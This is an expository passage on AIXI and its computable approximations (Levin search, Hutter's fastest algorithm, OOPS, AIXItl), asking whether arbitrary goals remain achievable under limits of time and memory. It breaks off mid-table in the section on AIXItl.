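# Computable approximations of AIXI and whether arbitrary goals survive resource bounds

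## AIXI, its replaceable goal, and the step to real machines

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter first proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, in 2000. AIXI combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives more weight to simpler explanations of the data, with sequential decision theory, the study of how to choose a series of actions whose results are uncertain. Together they give a formula for the best next action in an environment the agent does not know. No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, so researchers have developed computable approximations.

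The formula is also used in arguments about the goals of intelligent machines. It includes the agent's goal, which can be replaced without changing the rest of the formula. Some writers take this as proof that high intelligence can go with any goal, a claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). But AIXI cannot be built, so the argument applies to real machines only if agents with limited time and memory can also be given any goal.

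### Agent, environment and reward

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and then receives a percept as its input. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. The environment is a program or a probability distribution that gives the next percept for every history and action. That percept may depend on anything that has happened since the first cycle.

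The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards. When it plans, it adds up reward over a number of future cycles called the horizon. Hutter illustrates the effect of the horizon with chess, where each cycle is one move and the only reward is a 1 at the end of a game the agent has won. An agent with a horizon of one cycle plays terribly, because almost no single move brings a reward. It would still play very badly if it earned small rewards for the pieces on the board. If the horizon is much longer than a game, the same agent tries to win as many games as it can as quickly as possible.

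A utility function is a more general way to write down a goal. It scores whole histories or outcomes, and the sum of rewards is one such function.

### From a known world to an unknown one

Hutter builds the formula from an easy case, in which the environment is a known program *q* with no randomness. Every policy *p* then leads to one history and one total reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest total. If the agent has finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, it can find that policy by checking every possible behaviour in advance.

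Now let the environment be random, with known probabilities *μ*. The agent can no longer compare totals, so it compares expected totals. Write *h* for the history, *a* for an action and *e* for a percept with reward *r(e)*. The value of a history, meaning the reward that the best policy can expect from there on, is

$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_e \mu(e \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r(e) + V(hae)\,\bigr]$$

with a value of zero once the last cycle is over. The calculation starts at the end. For the last cycle, the agent averages the reward over the possible percepts for each action and takes the action with the best average. For the cycle before that, it does the same but adds the value it has just worked out, and so on back to the present.

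What remains is that a real agent does not know *μ*. Hutter's solution is to put the universal mixture in its place. This is a weighted sum over all computable environments, in which a program of length *ℓ(q)* bits has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. Programs whose output contradicts the history drop out. In cycle *k* of a life of *m* cycles, AIXI chooses

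$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The inner sum represents the agent's belief by adding the weights of all programs that would output these percepts given these actions. The bracketed sum of rewards is the goal, and the alternating sums and maxima are the planning.

Solomonoff gave good reason to trust the mixture as a predictor. He proved that if a computable distribution *μ* generates a sequence of bits, the sum of the mixture's expected squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for *μ*, plus a constant. For a world whose rules take 1,000 bits to write down, the sum is at most about 350 plus that constant. Because the sum is finite, the expected error at each step must shrink towards zero.

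The guarantees for action are weaker. Hutter notes that no comparable bound can hold for any agent that acts, and he expects AIXI to be universally optimal but has not proved it. Later work went against this expectation. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), a survey of AIXI and its variants, reports that AIXI does not explore enough to become optimal in the long run. It also reports, citing Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that a badly chosen prior (the initial weights on environments) can make AIXI perform poorly forever.

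AIXI is uncomputable because the inner sum ranges over infinitely many programs, including some that run forever without producing another percept, and no algorithm can always identify those programs.

### One belief, two goals

A small example shows how the parts fit together. An agent has two buttons, left and right, and one cycle left to live. After it presses a button, a lamp lights up green or red. Suppose that only three programs fit the history so far. (The real mixture would contain infinitely many.)

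| Program | Length | Weight | Share of belief | Lamp after left | Lamp after right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/2 | green | red |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/4 | green | green |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/4 | red | green |

Programs A and B both predict green after left, so the agent gives green a probability of 3/4 if it presses left. Only B and C predict green after right, so the probability is 1/2 if it presses right. If the reward is 1 for green and 0 for red, the expected reward is 0.75 for left and 0.5 for right, so the agent presses left.

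If the reward function is changed to give 1 for red and 0 for green, the table and the probabilities stay the same. Left now has an expected reward of 0.25 and right still has 0.5, so the agent presses right.

An agent design is goal-parameterized if the goal is a separate input, like this one, that can change while the rest of the design stays the same. Two agents with such a design can start with the same belief and update it by the same rule, yet come to believe different things because their goals lead them to different evidence. Suppose program A is the true environment. The agent that wants green presses left and sees green, which rules out C and leaves it with 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B. The agent that wants red presses right and sees red, which rules out both B and C, leaving only A.

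Aslanides and colleagues describe a real case of such a swap: knowledge-seeking agents, which get no reward from outside and try to learn as much as possible. In one version, the utility of a history is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's own mixture gave it. With logarithms to base 2, a history with probability 1/8 scores 3 and one with probability 1/2 scores only 1. In implementation, these agents differ from the ordinary reward-seeking agent only in their utility functions. Although this goal refers to the agent's belief, it can still be swapped without changing that belief, because the belief does not depend on the goal.

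### Which goals fit into the formula

The lamp example simplifies AIXI by treating the reward as a known function of what the agent sees. In standard AIXI, the environment sends the reward as part of the percept, so the programs in the mixture have to predict rewards as well as observations, and the agent has to learn from experience what earns it a reward. If someone changes the rule for handing out rewards, the formula stays the same, but the agent's beliefs change as the new rewards come in. Hutter intended humans to be part of the environment and to use the reward to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

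Much later, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) separated the goal from the universal mixture more cleanly in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that standard AIXI covers only agents that maximize an external reward signal, and replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function over entire histories, so environments need not produce rewards. They were motivated partly by AI alignment, for which they think a modular utility function that a user can specify may be desirable.

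Even this version does not work with every goal. Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history must determine its utility to within any chosen margin. Without that condition there may be no best policy. Their example is an agent that collects a reward once, the first time it takes a certain action, and gets 1 − 1/*t* if it does so in cycle *t*. Acting in cycle 2 earns 0.5 and acting in cycle 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more cycle, but an agent that always waits earns nothing. I think this is at most a minor exception to orthogonality, because an agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough and then acting.

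The sign of the rewards matters more. Some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts after a while, which can be interpreted as a chance that the agent dies. If no reward is negative, a computer can approximate the value of a policy through better and better lower estimates. Wyeth and Hutter show that this generally fails once rewards can be negative, and they note that such estimates can help to prove that AIXItl, the best-known computable version of AIXI, converges. Adding a large enough constant to every reward would make them all positive, but it can also change the goal. For example, an agent that loses 1 in every cycle does better if its history ends early, but if 2 is added to every reward, it does better if its history continues.

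AIXI's goal is also always a function of its percepts (and, in the general version, its actions), so it gives the same score to a room full of diamonds and a perfect film of such a room. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the orthogonality thesis, notes in *Orthogonality Thesis* that AIXItl "can only be formulated to care about direct functions of its sensory data".

### The argument from AIXI to orthogonality

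Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and by a final goal he means one that the agent pursues for its own sake. These definitions suit AIXI well because it predicts with the mixture and plans with the alternating sums and maxima, and neither favours one goal over another.

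Bostrom's thesis is about what is logically possible, and he says that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal may not be easy in practice. He also makes some exceptions for limited resources. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complex goal, and an agent may need processing power to connect its goal with its decisions. Later in the paper he adds that an agent may have reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to make a difference. None of this can happen to AIXI, which has unlimited storage and computation.

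Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues explicitly from AIXI, the theoretically best agent for its goal. AIXI is uncomputable, but it has computable variants, of which Armstrong names AIXItl and Gödel machines. He then argues, in an online draft of the paper, that these methods "work for whatever utility function is plugged into them", so in the extreme theoretical case the thesis "seems trivially true".

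Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, as described in *Gödel Machines*, starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its utility function, and a program that searches for proofs. It rewrites part of its code once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. A later overview, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), describes the goal as "an arbitrary user-defined utility function", which supports Armstrong's description. AIXItl is closer to AIXI and still uses rewards.

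Armstrong is more careful on this point in the journal version of his paper. He says that the methods work for any reward signal, limits the argument to measurable goals, and says only that the thesis "seems true". The limit matters because an agent with a reward signal pursues whatever the signal measures. Armstrong mentions that measuring a goal raises its own difficulties, but he sets them aside.

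His claim that AIXI is the best possible agent also looks too strong after the later results on bad priors and poor exploration. But the argument only requires an agent that is highly capable whatever its goal.

The amount of computation required is a more serious problem. Armstrong concedes at once that these agents are either impossible in practice or need "incredibly large amounts of computing resources". For AIXItl, Hutter gives a computation time of the order of *t* · 2^*l*, where *l* is the greatest program length allowed and *t* is the time allowed per cycle, so each extra bit in *l* doubles the computation time. Armstrong tries to get from these agents to real machines with a thought experiment in which an agent with unlimited resources designs one that can exist in our world.

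Armstrong also excludes from the thesis goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be less efficient, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. If a goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check, no agent with that goal can function intelligently on any reasonable scale. This exclusion seems fair, but it means that a goal can use up resources the agent needs for thinking. For agents that people could build, Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely but do not prove it.

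### Three claims about bounded agents

"A bounded agent can have any goal" can mean at least three things. AIXI satisfies all of them because its definition allows any goal to be plugged in and ignores how much computation the agent needs. When time and memory are limited, some of these meanings can hold while others fail.

**Design-time orthogonality** is the claim that for each goal some capable bounded agent exists. **Runtime orthogonality** is the claim that one bounded agent can take any goal and switch between goals while running. The distinction comes from Beren Millidge's essay *orthogonality is expensive*, which describes the ideal case of runtime orthogonality as a machine whose world model, planner and reward function can each be easily replaced. Millidge argues that this flexibility takes a lot of resources.

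The lamp example shows how the design-time claim can hold while the runtime claim fails. Suppose a device has one bit of memory, which stores "left" or "right", and it presses that button. Storing "left" is optimal if the goal is green and "right" if the goal is red, so each goal has an optimal one-bit agent. But neither device contains a replaceable reward function or a record of how likely each colour is. To take either goal on request, a device would have to store more, such as the best button for each colour. To take any rewards for the two colours, it could store the probability of green after each button and calculate the expected rewards whenever it is given new ones.

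**Strong orthogonality**, as Yudkowsky puts it, is the claim that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. He imagines aliens offering people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should be able to do it at least as well. Goals that no one could achieve, such as controlling a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe, do not count against the claim. A counterexample would be a goal that a hired agent could achieve but that an agent could not hold as its own without becoming less capable or more complicated. If an agent has special difficulty ensuring that it keeps its goal, Yudkowsky counts that as evidence against orthogonality, not as part of the difficulty of the goal.

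Strong orthogonality does not require runtime orthogonality, because it could be equally easy to build a separate specialist for every goal even if no specialist could change its goal. Design-time orthogonality is weaker than both. It would still hold if an agent for one goal needed a million times more computation than an agent for an equally hard goal.

Yudkowsky argues that the result carries over from unbounded agents to bounded ones. The known formulas for unbounded agents leave the choice of utility function open, and there is no known reason why one could shrink them to a practical size for some goals but not others. Anyone who thinks all AIs will come to value sapient life would have to say that the shrinking works only for agents with that value. This is a good reply to someone who expects every AI to converge on one particular morality. It is a weaker argument for strong orthogonality,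 because a practical agent has to take shortcuts, and the available shortcuts may well depend on its goal. Yudkowsky reports a similar doubt from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gives some significant probability to the possibility that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful bounded systems, for example because training can adequately supervise only goals about sense data.

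## Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm

AIXI's belief covers every program, including those that never finish, so a real machine must search through programs without getting stuck. Levin search does this by running all programs in parallel until one produces an answer that passes a check. Hutter's fastest algorithm searches for proofs that some program solves a specified problem quickly, and runs the best one proved so far. Although neither algorithm is an agent, each accepts any goal of a certain form, and the computation it needs can be quantified.

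### Levin search

The mathematician Leonid Levin published his search method in the Soviet Union in a two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). He mainly wanted to show that several well-known problems are equally hard, and he stated the method as a single theorem near the end, without a proof. Russian papers of the time were famous for leaving out proofs, according to *The Levin Translation* (2024), a post about the paper on the blog Computational Complexity.

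Levin search applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. Levin defines a search problem as "given *x*, find a *y* such that *A*(*x*, *y*) holds", where a program can check *A* in time polynomial in the length of *x*. Factoring is an example. It may be hard to find two numbers whose product is *x*, but it is easy to check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

Suppose there are two candidate programs and nobody knows which is faster. Hutter's short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes the obvious solution of running both at half speed. The answer then arrives in at most twice the time the faster program would take alone. Levin search extends this to all programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot get equal shares of the time. Instead, a program *p* of *ℓ(p)* bits gets the share $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program's code is the beginning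 of another's.

An ordinary computer can carry out the search in rounds:

1. Set a time limit *T* of 2 steps.
2. Run every program of length at most $\log_2 T$ for $T \cdot 2^{-\ell(p)}$ steps, which include the steps needed to check its output.
3. If an output passes the check, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise double *T* and go back to step 2.

A program that never finishes does no harm because it only ever uses up its own share. Now suppose that some program *p* solves the problem in *t* steps, including the check. It succeeds once its share of *T* is at least *t*, so *T* has to reach $2^{\ell(p)} \cdot t$. If all programs ran truly in parallel, that would also be the limit on the total:

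$$\text{time} \le 2^{\ell(p)} \cdot t$$

The rounds add a small factor. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a bound of $2^{\ell(p)+1} \cdot t$ and credits the proof to Solomonoff. The total can be almost twice that if the last round is longer than necessary. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, even if nobody has written it.

The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ does not depend on *x*, so computer scientists call it a constant. The times below assume a machine that runs 10^18 steps a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers.

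| Length of the solver | Factor | Search time if the solver needs 1 step | Search time if it needs a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 microsecond | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1 second | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years | 40 billion years |

A 100-bit program takes up as much space as about 12 typed characters, and most useful programs are far longer.

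Levin search finds an answer sooner through a program that is 30 bits longer only if that program is about a billion times faster. Suppose the task is to factor a 30-digit number. A 20-bit program tries every possible divisor, which can take 10^15 steps, and a 50-bit program uses a cleverer method that takes 10^6. (The lengths are invented.) Levin search would reach the factors through the shorter program after about 2^20 × 10^15 steps and through the longer one after about 2^50 × 10^6. Both come to roughly 10^21 steps, or 17 minutes at 10^18 steps per second. At that speed, the longer program alone would finish in a trillionth of a second.

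The check specifies the goal. If the factoring check is replaced with one that accepts a map coloring in which no neighbors share a color, the same programs with the same shares of running time will produce a coloring. Levin search is therefore goal-parameterized for every goal that has a check. The search time varies with the goal, though, because it depends on how short a fast solver can be and how long each check takes. The check also tests only the output, so passing it doesn't show what the successful program would do on another task.

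Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, he points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove deep theorems, so he thinks brains must contain some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. His 1973 paper gives this idea some support. It lists six problems to which every other search problem can be converted quickly, so an efficient method for any of them would serve every goal that has a quick check. That would be close to runtime orthogonality for such goals. But nobody has found such a method, and the same paper reports that mathematicians already believed these problems take exponential time. Levin calls his view of the brain just a feeling, and whether the constant can be small remains an open question.

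### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Many well-defined problems have no quick way to check an answer. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) gives the example of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. As far as he knew, checking a product took about as long as computing it by the fastest known method, and Levin search would have to repeat that check an enormous number of times. Another example is deciding whether a logical formula can be true. If it cannot, no assignment of truth values will pass the check, and Levin search runs forever.

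Hutter replaces the check with a formal specification *p\**. This can be a slow program that computes the right answers, or a mathematical description of them. His algorithm then runs three processes at the same time:

- **Process A** gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all proofs in a formal system of logic, shortest first. Some proofs show that a program *p* gives the same output as *p\** for every input and that its running time never exceeds a bound $t_p$. Process A adds each such program to a list, together with its bound.
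- **Process B** gets another 10%. It calculates the listed bounds for the current input *x* and keeps track of the program with the lowest one. Like Levin search, it gives less time to longer entries.
- **Process C** gets the remaining 80% and runs the best program found so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each time starts afresh with whichever program is now the best. When a program finishes, process C returns the output and stops all three processes.

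Hutter proves that, for every program *p* that has such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on *x*. The 5 comes from process C. Its restarts, and the chance that its last limit is longer than necessary, cost at most four times $t_p$, and since it gets only 80% of the computer, this becomes 4/0.8 = 5. Hutter could bring the factor close to 4 by giving process C a larger share, and Schmidhuber's *The New AI* reports that it can come as close to 1 as one likes.

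The textbook method for multiplying matrices takes about 2*n*³ steps and can serve as the specification. Volker Strassen discovered another method that takes about *c* · *n*^2.81 steps, for some large number *c*. If a user supplies only the textbook method, process A will eventually find a proof that Strassen's method gives the same products, and for large enough matrices the user waits at most about five times as long as Strassen's method would take. If a provably correct method exists that takes *d* · *n*² log *n* steps, Hutter's algorithm already takes at most about five times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even if nobody knows the method.

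This remarkable result depends on what "large enough" means. There are fewer than $2^{\ell+1}$ proofs of up to *ℓ* bits, and each takes about *ℓ*² steps to check. With the shares of the three processes taken into account, the additive constant is

$$c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell+1} \cdot O(\ell^2)$$

where *ℓ* is now the length of the proof for *p*. The *O* hides a fixed factor. If that factor is 1, a proof of only 100 bits costs about 10^36 steps. A machine that performed 10^18 steps a second for a century would complete about 3 × 10^27, so it would still be short by a factor of 300 million. A proof of 1,000 bits, which is still only about 125 characters, costs about 10^309 steps.

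A constant that does not depend on the input matters less as inputs grow without limit, but real machines only handle inputs of limited size. A faster program can save at most the time the slow program would have taken, so it can make up for an overhead of 10^36 steps on one input only if the slow program would need more than 10^36 steps, which no real machine could complete. Hutter notes that process A does not use the input, so it can keep its results for later inputs and incur the overhead only once. Even spread over a billion inputs, however, the overhead would be 10^27 steps for each. Until process A finds a faster program, process C runs the original one. On any realistic matrix, then, Hutter's algorithm would in effect be the textbook method, up to five times slower.

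Hutter admits that his bounds on the constants are "tremendous" and notes that even 10^42 counts as *O*(1) in the usual notation. The multiplier $d_p$ is also exponential, in the combined length of the program and its bound. This hardly matters if the bound is quick to calculate. For problems such as the traveling salesman problem, where Hutter says no good bound can be calculated quickly, the guarantee again contains a huge multiplicative factor, as in Levin search. He suggests that better theorem provers could shrink the constants and, more speculatively, that special proofs that are very fast to check could reduce them to their logarithms.

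The goal enters Hutter's algorithm as the specification *p\**, so a user can change the goal by replacing *p\** and keep the same three processes. The algorithm ignores every program that has no correctness proof, so it will never use the fastest program for a goal if that program is correct but cannot be proved so. The guarantee that the output meets the goal also depends on the proof system. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with observing that this system cannot prove the whole algorithm correct, because such a proof would also show that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

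### Reusing earlier solutions

Both algorithms start from scratch on every new problem. According to Chedid, Solomonoff proposed fixing this in 1985 by letting the machine store its solutions and refer to them in later programs. A reference can be much shorter than the code it stands for, and each bit saved halves the search time.

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) extends Levin search to a series of tasks. Its algorithm, OOPS, solves the tasks in order and permanently stores each successful program. On each new task, it spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program and half on new programs, which can call, copy or edit anything in storage. OOPS uses the probability of each possible next instruction instead of fixed lengths in bits, and a program can change these probabilities while the search is still writing the rest of it.

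Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes. The player must move all the disks from the first peg to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, so searching through sequences of moves is hopeless. But a short program can solve the puzzle for any *n* by calling itself. It moves the top *n* − 1 disks out of the way, then the largest disk, then the others back on top of it. A solution is easy to check, because the puzzle is solved once the first two pegs are empty.

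OOPS ran for a week on a personal computer, with 71 basic instructions to choose from, without solving the Towers of Hanoi for more than 3 disks. Schmidhuber then added two instructions and started with easier tasks, writing *n* ones followed by *n* twos for every *n* up to 30. OOPS solved these in about 0.3 days, most of them with a program that calls itself. Within a few more days it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks, and ran it for every number up to 30. The 60 tasks took about four days and 6.8 × 10^11 steps altogether. Schmidhuber reports that planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15 disks.

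The earlier tasks helped indirectly. The Hanoi program begins with three instructions that raise the probability of every instruction used in the program for ones and twos, including those a program needs to define a procedure and call itself. This increased the probability of finding the Hanoi program from a little under 10^-13 to about 10^-10. In Levin's terms, the program became about 10 bits shorter. Schmidhuber puts the speed-up at a factor of about 1,000, which cut the search from years to days.

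Schmidhuber also lists the help he gave OOPS. He represented each peg by a number, supplied instructions for moving a disk and exchanging pegs, and raised the probability of instructions useful for the task. He writes that, with hindsight, he could have allowed only the seven instructions the solution needs, and that OOPS would then have solved the 10-disk problem in under an hour without solving easier tasks first. Since probabilities must add up to 1, such choices make programs for other goals less likely or rule them out. He treats search time as a measure of how well the initial settings suit the task.

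OOPS can still accept any task whose solutions can be checked, and Schmidhuber calculates that its method of dividing time slows the search by at most about a factor of four. But stored solutions don't help with an unrelated task. Schmidhuber acknowledges that most possible pairs of solutions share nothing that would help a search, and replies that the problems people care about are not a random sample and tend to be closely related. This is a good defense of OOPS as a practical method, but it gives less support to the idea that a bounded machine can take up any goal equally well, because an arbitrary goal need not resemble anything the machine has done before.

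Even with reuse, search time still grows exponentially with the length of the new part of a solution. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limit of 10^51 operations a second per kilogram, might need less than a minute to find a new 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. If the new part were 300 bits long, the computer would not find it even after centuries of searching.

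In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) apply these ideas to agents built on language models. They prove that, for tasks with a checker, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training equals the information that the training data shares with the solution. Ten shared bits allow a speed-up of about 1,000, as with the Hanoi program. With no shared information, a solver can still succeed by brute force, but training does not speed it up. So a solver whose speed comes from experience is fast only at goals that resemble its experience in some way. Achille and Soatto call their setting narrow, because in most real problems a system also has to learn from data. They also leave out cases where it has to learn the reward itself.

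### Goals that fit neither algorithm

A goal can be checked if a program can quickly recognize a good answer. It can be specified if the right answer has a formal description, however slow the answer would be to compute.

| Goal | Quick check? | Formal specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | Yes: multiply the factors | Yes: try every divisor |
| Multiply two matrices | None fast enough, as far as Hutter knew | Yes: the textbook method |
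| Find the best move in chess | None known | Yes: search the whole game tree |
| Drive a car well | No | No |
| Earn the most reward in an unknown world | No | Only one that no program can compute |

Hutter observes in his AIXI paper that perfect chess would be trivial with unlimited computation, but driving a car would not, because defining the problem is already a challenge. He says his fastest algorithm does not help at all with such poorly specified problems.

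Goals that involve action can be handled in a known world with a limited number of cycles, where an exhaustive check of all behaviors can serve as the specification. In an unknown world, the agent learns how good a policy is by following it, which can change the world for every later attempt. OOPS, for example, needs to restore its environment exactly after each failed program. This is possible with a simulated robot arm, but Schmidhuber warns that it may not be with a real one. Chance adds another difficulty, since the same policy can do well once and badly the next time. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin search to random tasks and policies, but notes that the original method assumes a fast way to verify a policy.

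Checking past results is not enough to find the best policy. In an example from Schmidhuber, an agent can open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial *n*, the left box contains 100*n* Swiss francs and the right box contains 2^*n*, but the agent does not know these formulas. The left box is better in each of the first nine trials (900 francs against 512 in the ninth), so a search for the policy with the best past results will choose the left box. In the tenth trial, however, the left box contains 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024. To choose correctly, the agent has to predict rewards it has not yet seen, as AIXI does with its universal mixture.

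AIXI's formula specifies the best action in an unknown world, given that mixture, but it cannot serve as *p\** in Hutter's algorithm. No program computes the formula, so process A could search forever without finding one provably equivalent to it. AIXItl also searches for proofs, but only for proofs that a program never overestimates its expected reward.

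## AIXItl: the best program within a length and time limit

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that a computer cannot even approximate the standard version of AIXI with an infinite horizon, but can approximate, though not calculate exactly, a version that accepts slightly worse actions. There is no limit on how long that version might take to reach a good action, so Hutter also designed agents with fixed limits on computation. One of these, AIXItl, runs many short programs for a limited time in each cycle and takes the action of the program with the highest rating.

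### How far AIXI is from computable

A function is limit computable if a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if the program never indicates that it has settled. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. But an algorithm can guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if the program stops. The final guess is always right, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final. Leike and Hutter think that a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to serve as an ideal, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it and it could not guide practical research.

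No version of AIXI is computable in the ordinary sense, and the proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's actions. Then some computable environment would contain a copy of that program. This environment would give no reward while the agent's actions matched the copy's, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviated. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But because this environment has a positive weight in the universal mixture, the reward AIXI expected from deviating would always stay above some fixed positive amount. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate, and the program's calculation would be wrong.

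Leike and Hutter give two reasons why AIXI isn't limit computable either. The first is that two actions may have exactly the same value, so as the estimates improve, the choice between them might never settle. The second is the infinite horizon, because the standard definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then everything ends, while the other gives a tiny reward once and the environment continues without further reward. Under the standard definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. Their proof that AIXI is not limit computable holds for particular choices of the universal machine, which is in effect the programming language in which AIXI measures program length.

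Ties between actions don't matter if the agent only has to be ε-optimal, which means that its expected reward is within ε of the best possible after every history. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the best policy has an expected reward of 0.70, any policy with an expected reward above 0.69 is good enough. The agent can find one by estimating the value of each action to within 0.005 and taking the action with the highest estimate. The infinite horizon is no longer an obstacle if the agent also counts the rewards it receives before an environment ends. With both changes, and as long as no reward is negative, AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine.

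This result concerns what a computer could do with unlimited time. Hutter had already warned that approximations of this kind converge extremely slowly and have no direct practical use.

### A mixture of short and fast environments

Hutter's first bounded agent limits the environments that the agent considers. It keeps only those whose programs have at most *l* bits and take at most *t* steps:

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\; t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

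Each *ρ* is a program that gives the probabilities of the percepts *e* for a series of actions *a*. As the limits grow, the sum approaches the universal mixture. Hutter says that many prediction and classification problems come from environments whose programs are short and fast enough to fit within the limits. He is less sure about games, where the environment includes an opponent whose behavior may be hard to compute, and he gives the chemistry of biomolecules as a physical example of the same difficulty.

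The agent plans exactly as AIXI does. If there are |*A*| possible actions, |*E*| possible percepts and a horizon of *h* cycles, its computation time per cycle is

$$O\bigl(|A|^h \cdot |E|^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t\bigr)$$

There are about $2^l$ environment programs, each takes up to *t* steps, and the agent must consider every possible sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. With two actions, two percepts, a horizon of 20 cycles, 20-bit programs and 1,000 steps per program, this comes to about 10^21 steps. A machine running 10^18 steps a second would need 19 minutes to choose one action.

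The goal is as easy to replace here as in AIXI, because the planner only adds up rewards at the end of each possible future. But the computing time depends on how far ahead the goal requires the agent to plan. In the example, every extra cycle multiplies the time by four, so switching from a goal that requires planning 20 cycles ahead to one that requires 30 raises the time per action from 19 minutes to 38 years.

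Hutter compares AIXItl with planners that already know the environment and check every possible future. AIXItl should do at least as well as any of them, but it takes $2^l$ times as long. He considers this result useless in practice even without the factor of $2^l$, because a brute-force chess program with a reasonable amount of time per move plays very poorly. A good chess program examines only some lines of play, and it can reuse work from earlier moves, whereas these planners start from scratch in every cycle.

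### Programs that rate themselves

AIXItl instead limits the agent's own programs. Its candidates are programs that choose actions by any method, provided they have at most *l* bits and take at most *t* steps per cycle. A candidate might contain a model of the environment, a table of good moves or a shortcut.

The ideal way to compare candidates would be to calculate how much reward each can expect under the universal mixture. Since no program can calculate this exactly, every candidate has to output two things in each cycle: an action, and a rating that estimates its own expected reward from then on. A useless program could output a rating of a billion, so Hutter admits only programs that provably never overrate themselves. If $w_k$ is the rating of program *p* in cycle *k*, and $V_k(p)$ is the reward that the universal mixture expects if *p* chooses all actions from then on, the proof must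 show that

$$w_k \le V_k(p) \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history}$$

The condition also applies to histories that *p* would never have produced, because other programs may have chosen the earlier actions. Hutter calls a program that meets this condition a valid approximation.

AIXItl carries out the first three of these steps once, before it starts to act, and repeats the others in every cycle:

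1. Generate all strings of $l_P$ bits, check which of them are proofs that some program never overrates itself, and keep those programs.
2. Discard programs longer than *l* bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it has not produced a rating and an action after *t* steps in a cycle, stop it, set its rating to 0 and choose an arbitrary action for it.
4. Give every program the latest action and percept, and let it continue from where it was at the end of the previous cycle.
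5. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Suppose there are only four programs, with these invented values in the current cycle:

| Program | Expected reward | Rating | Proof that it never overrates itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
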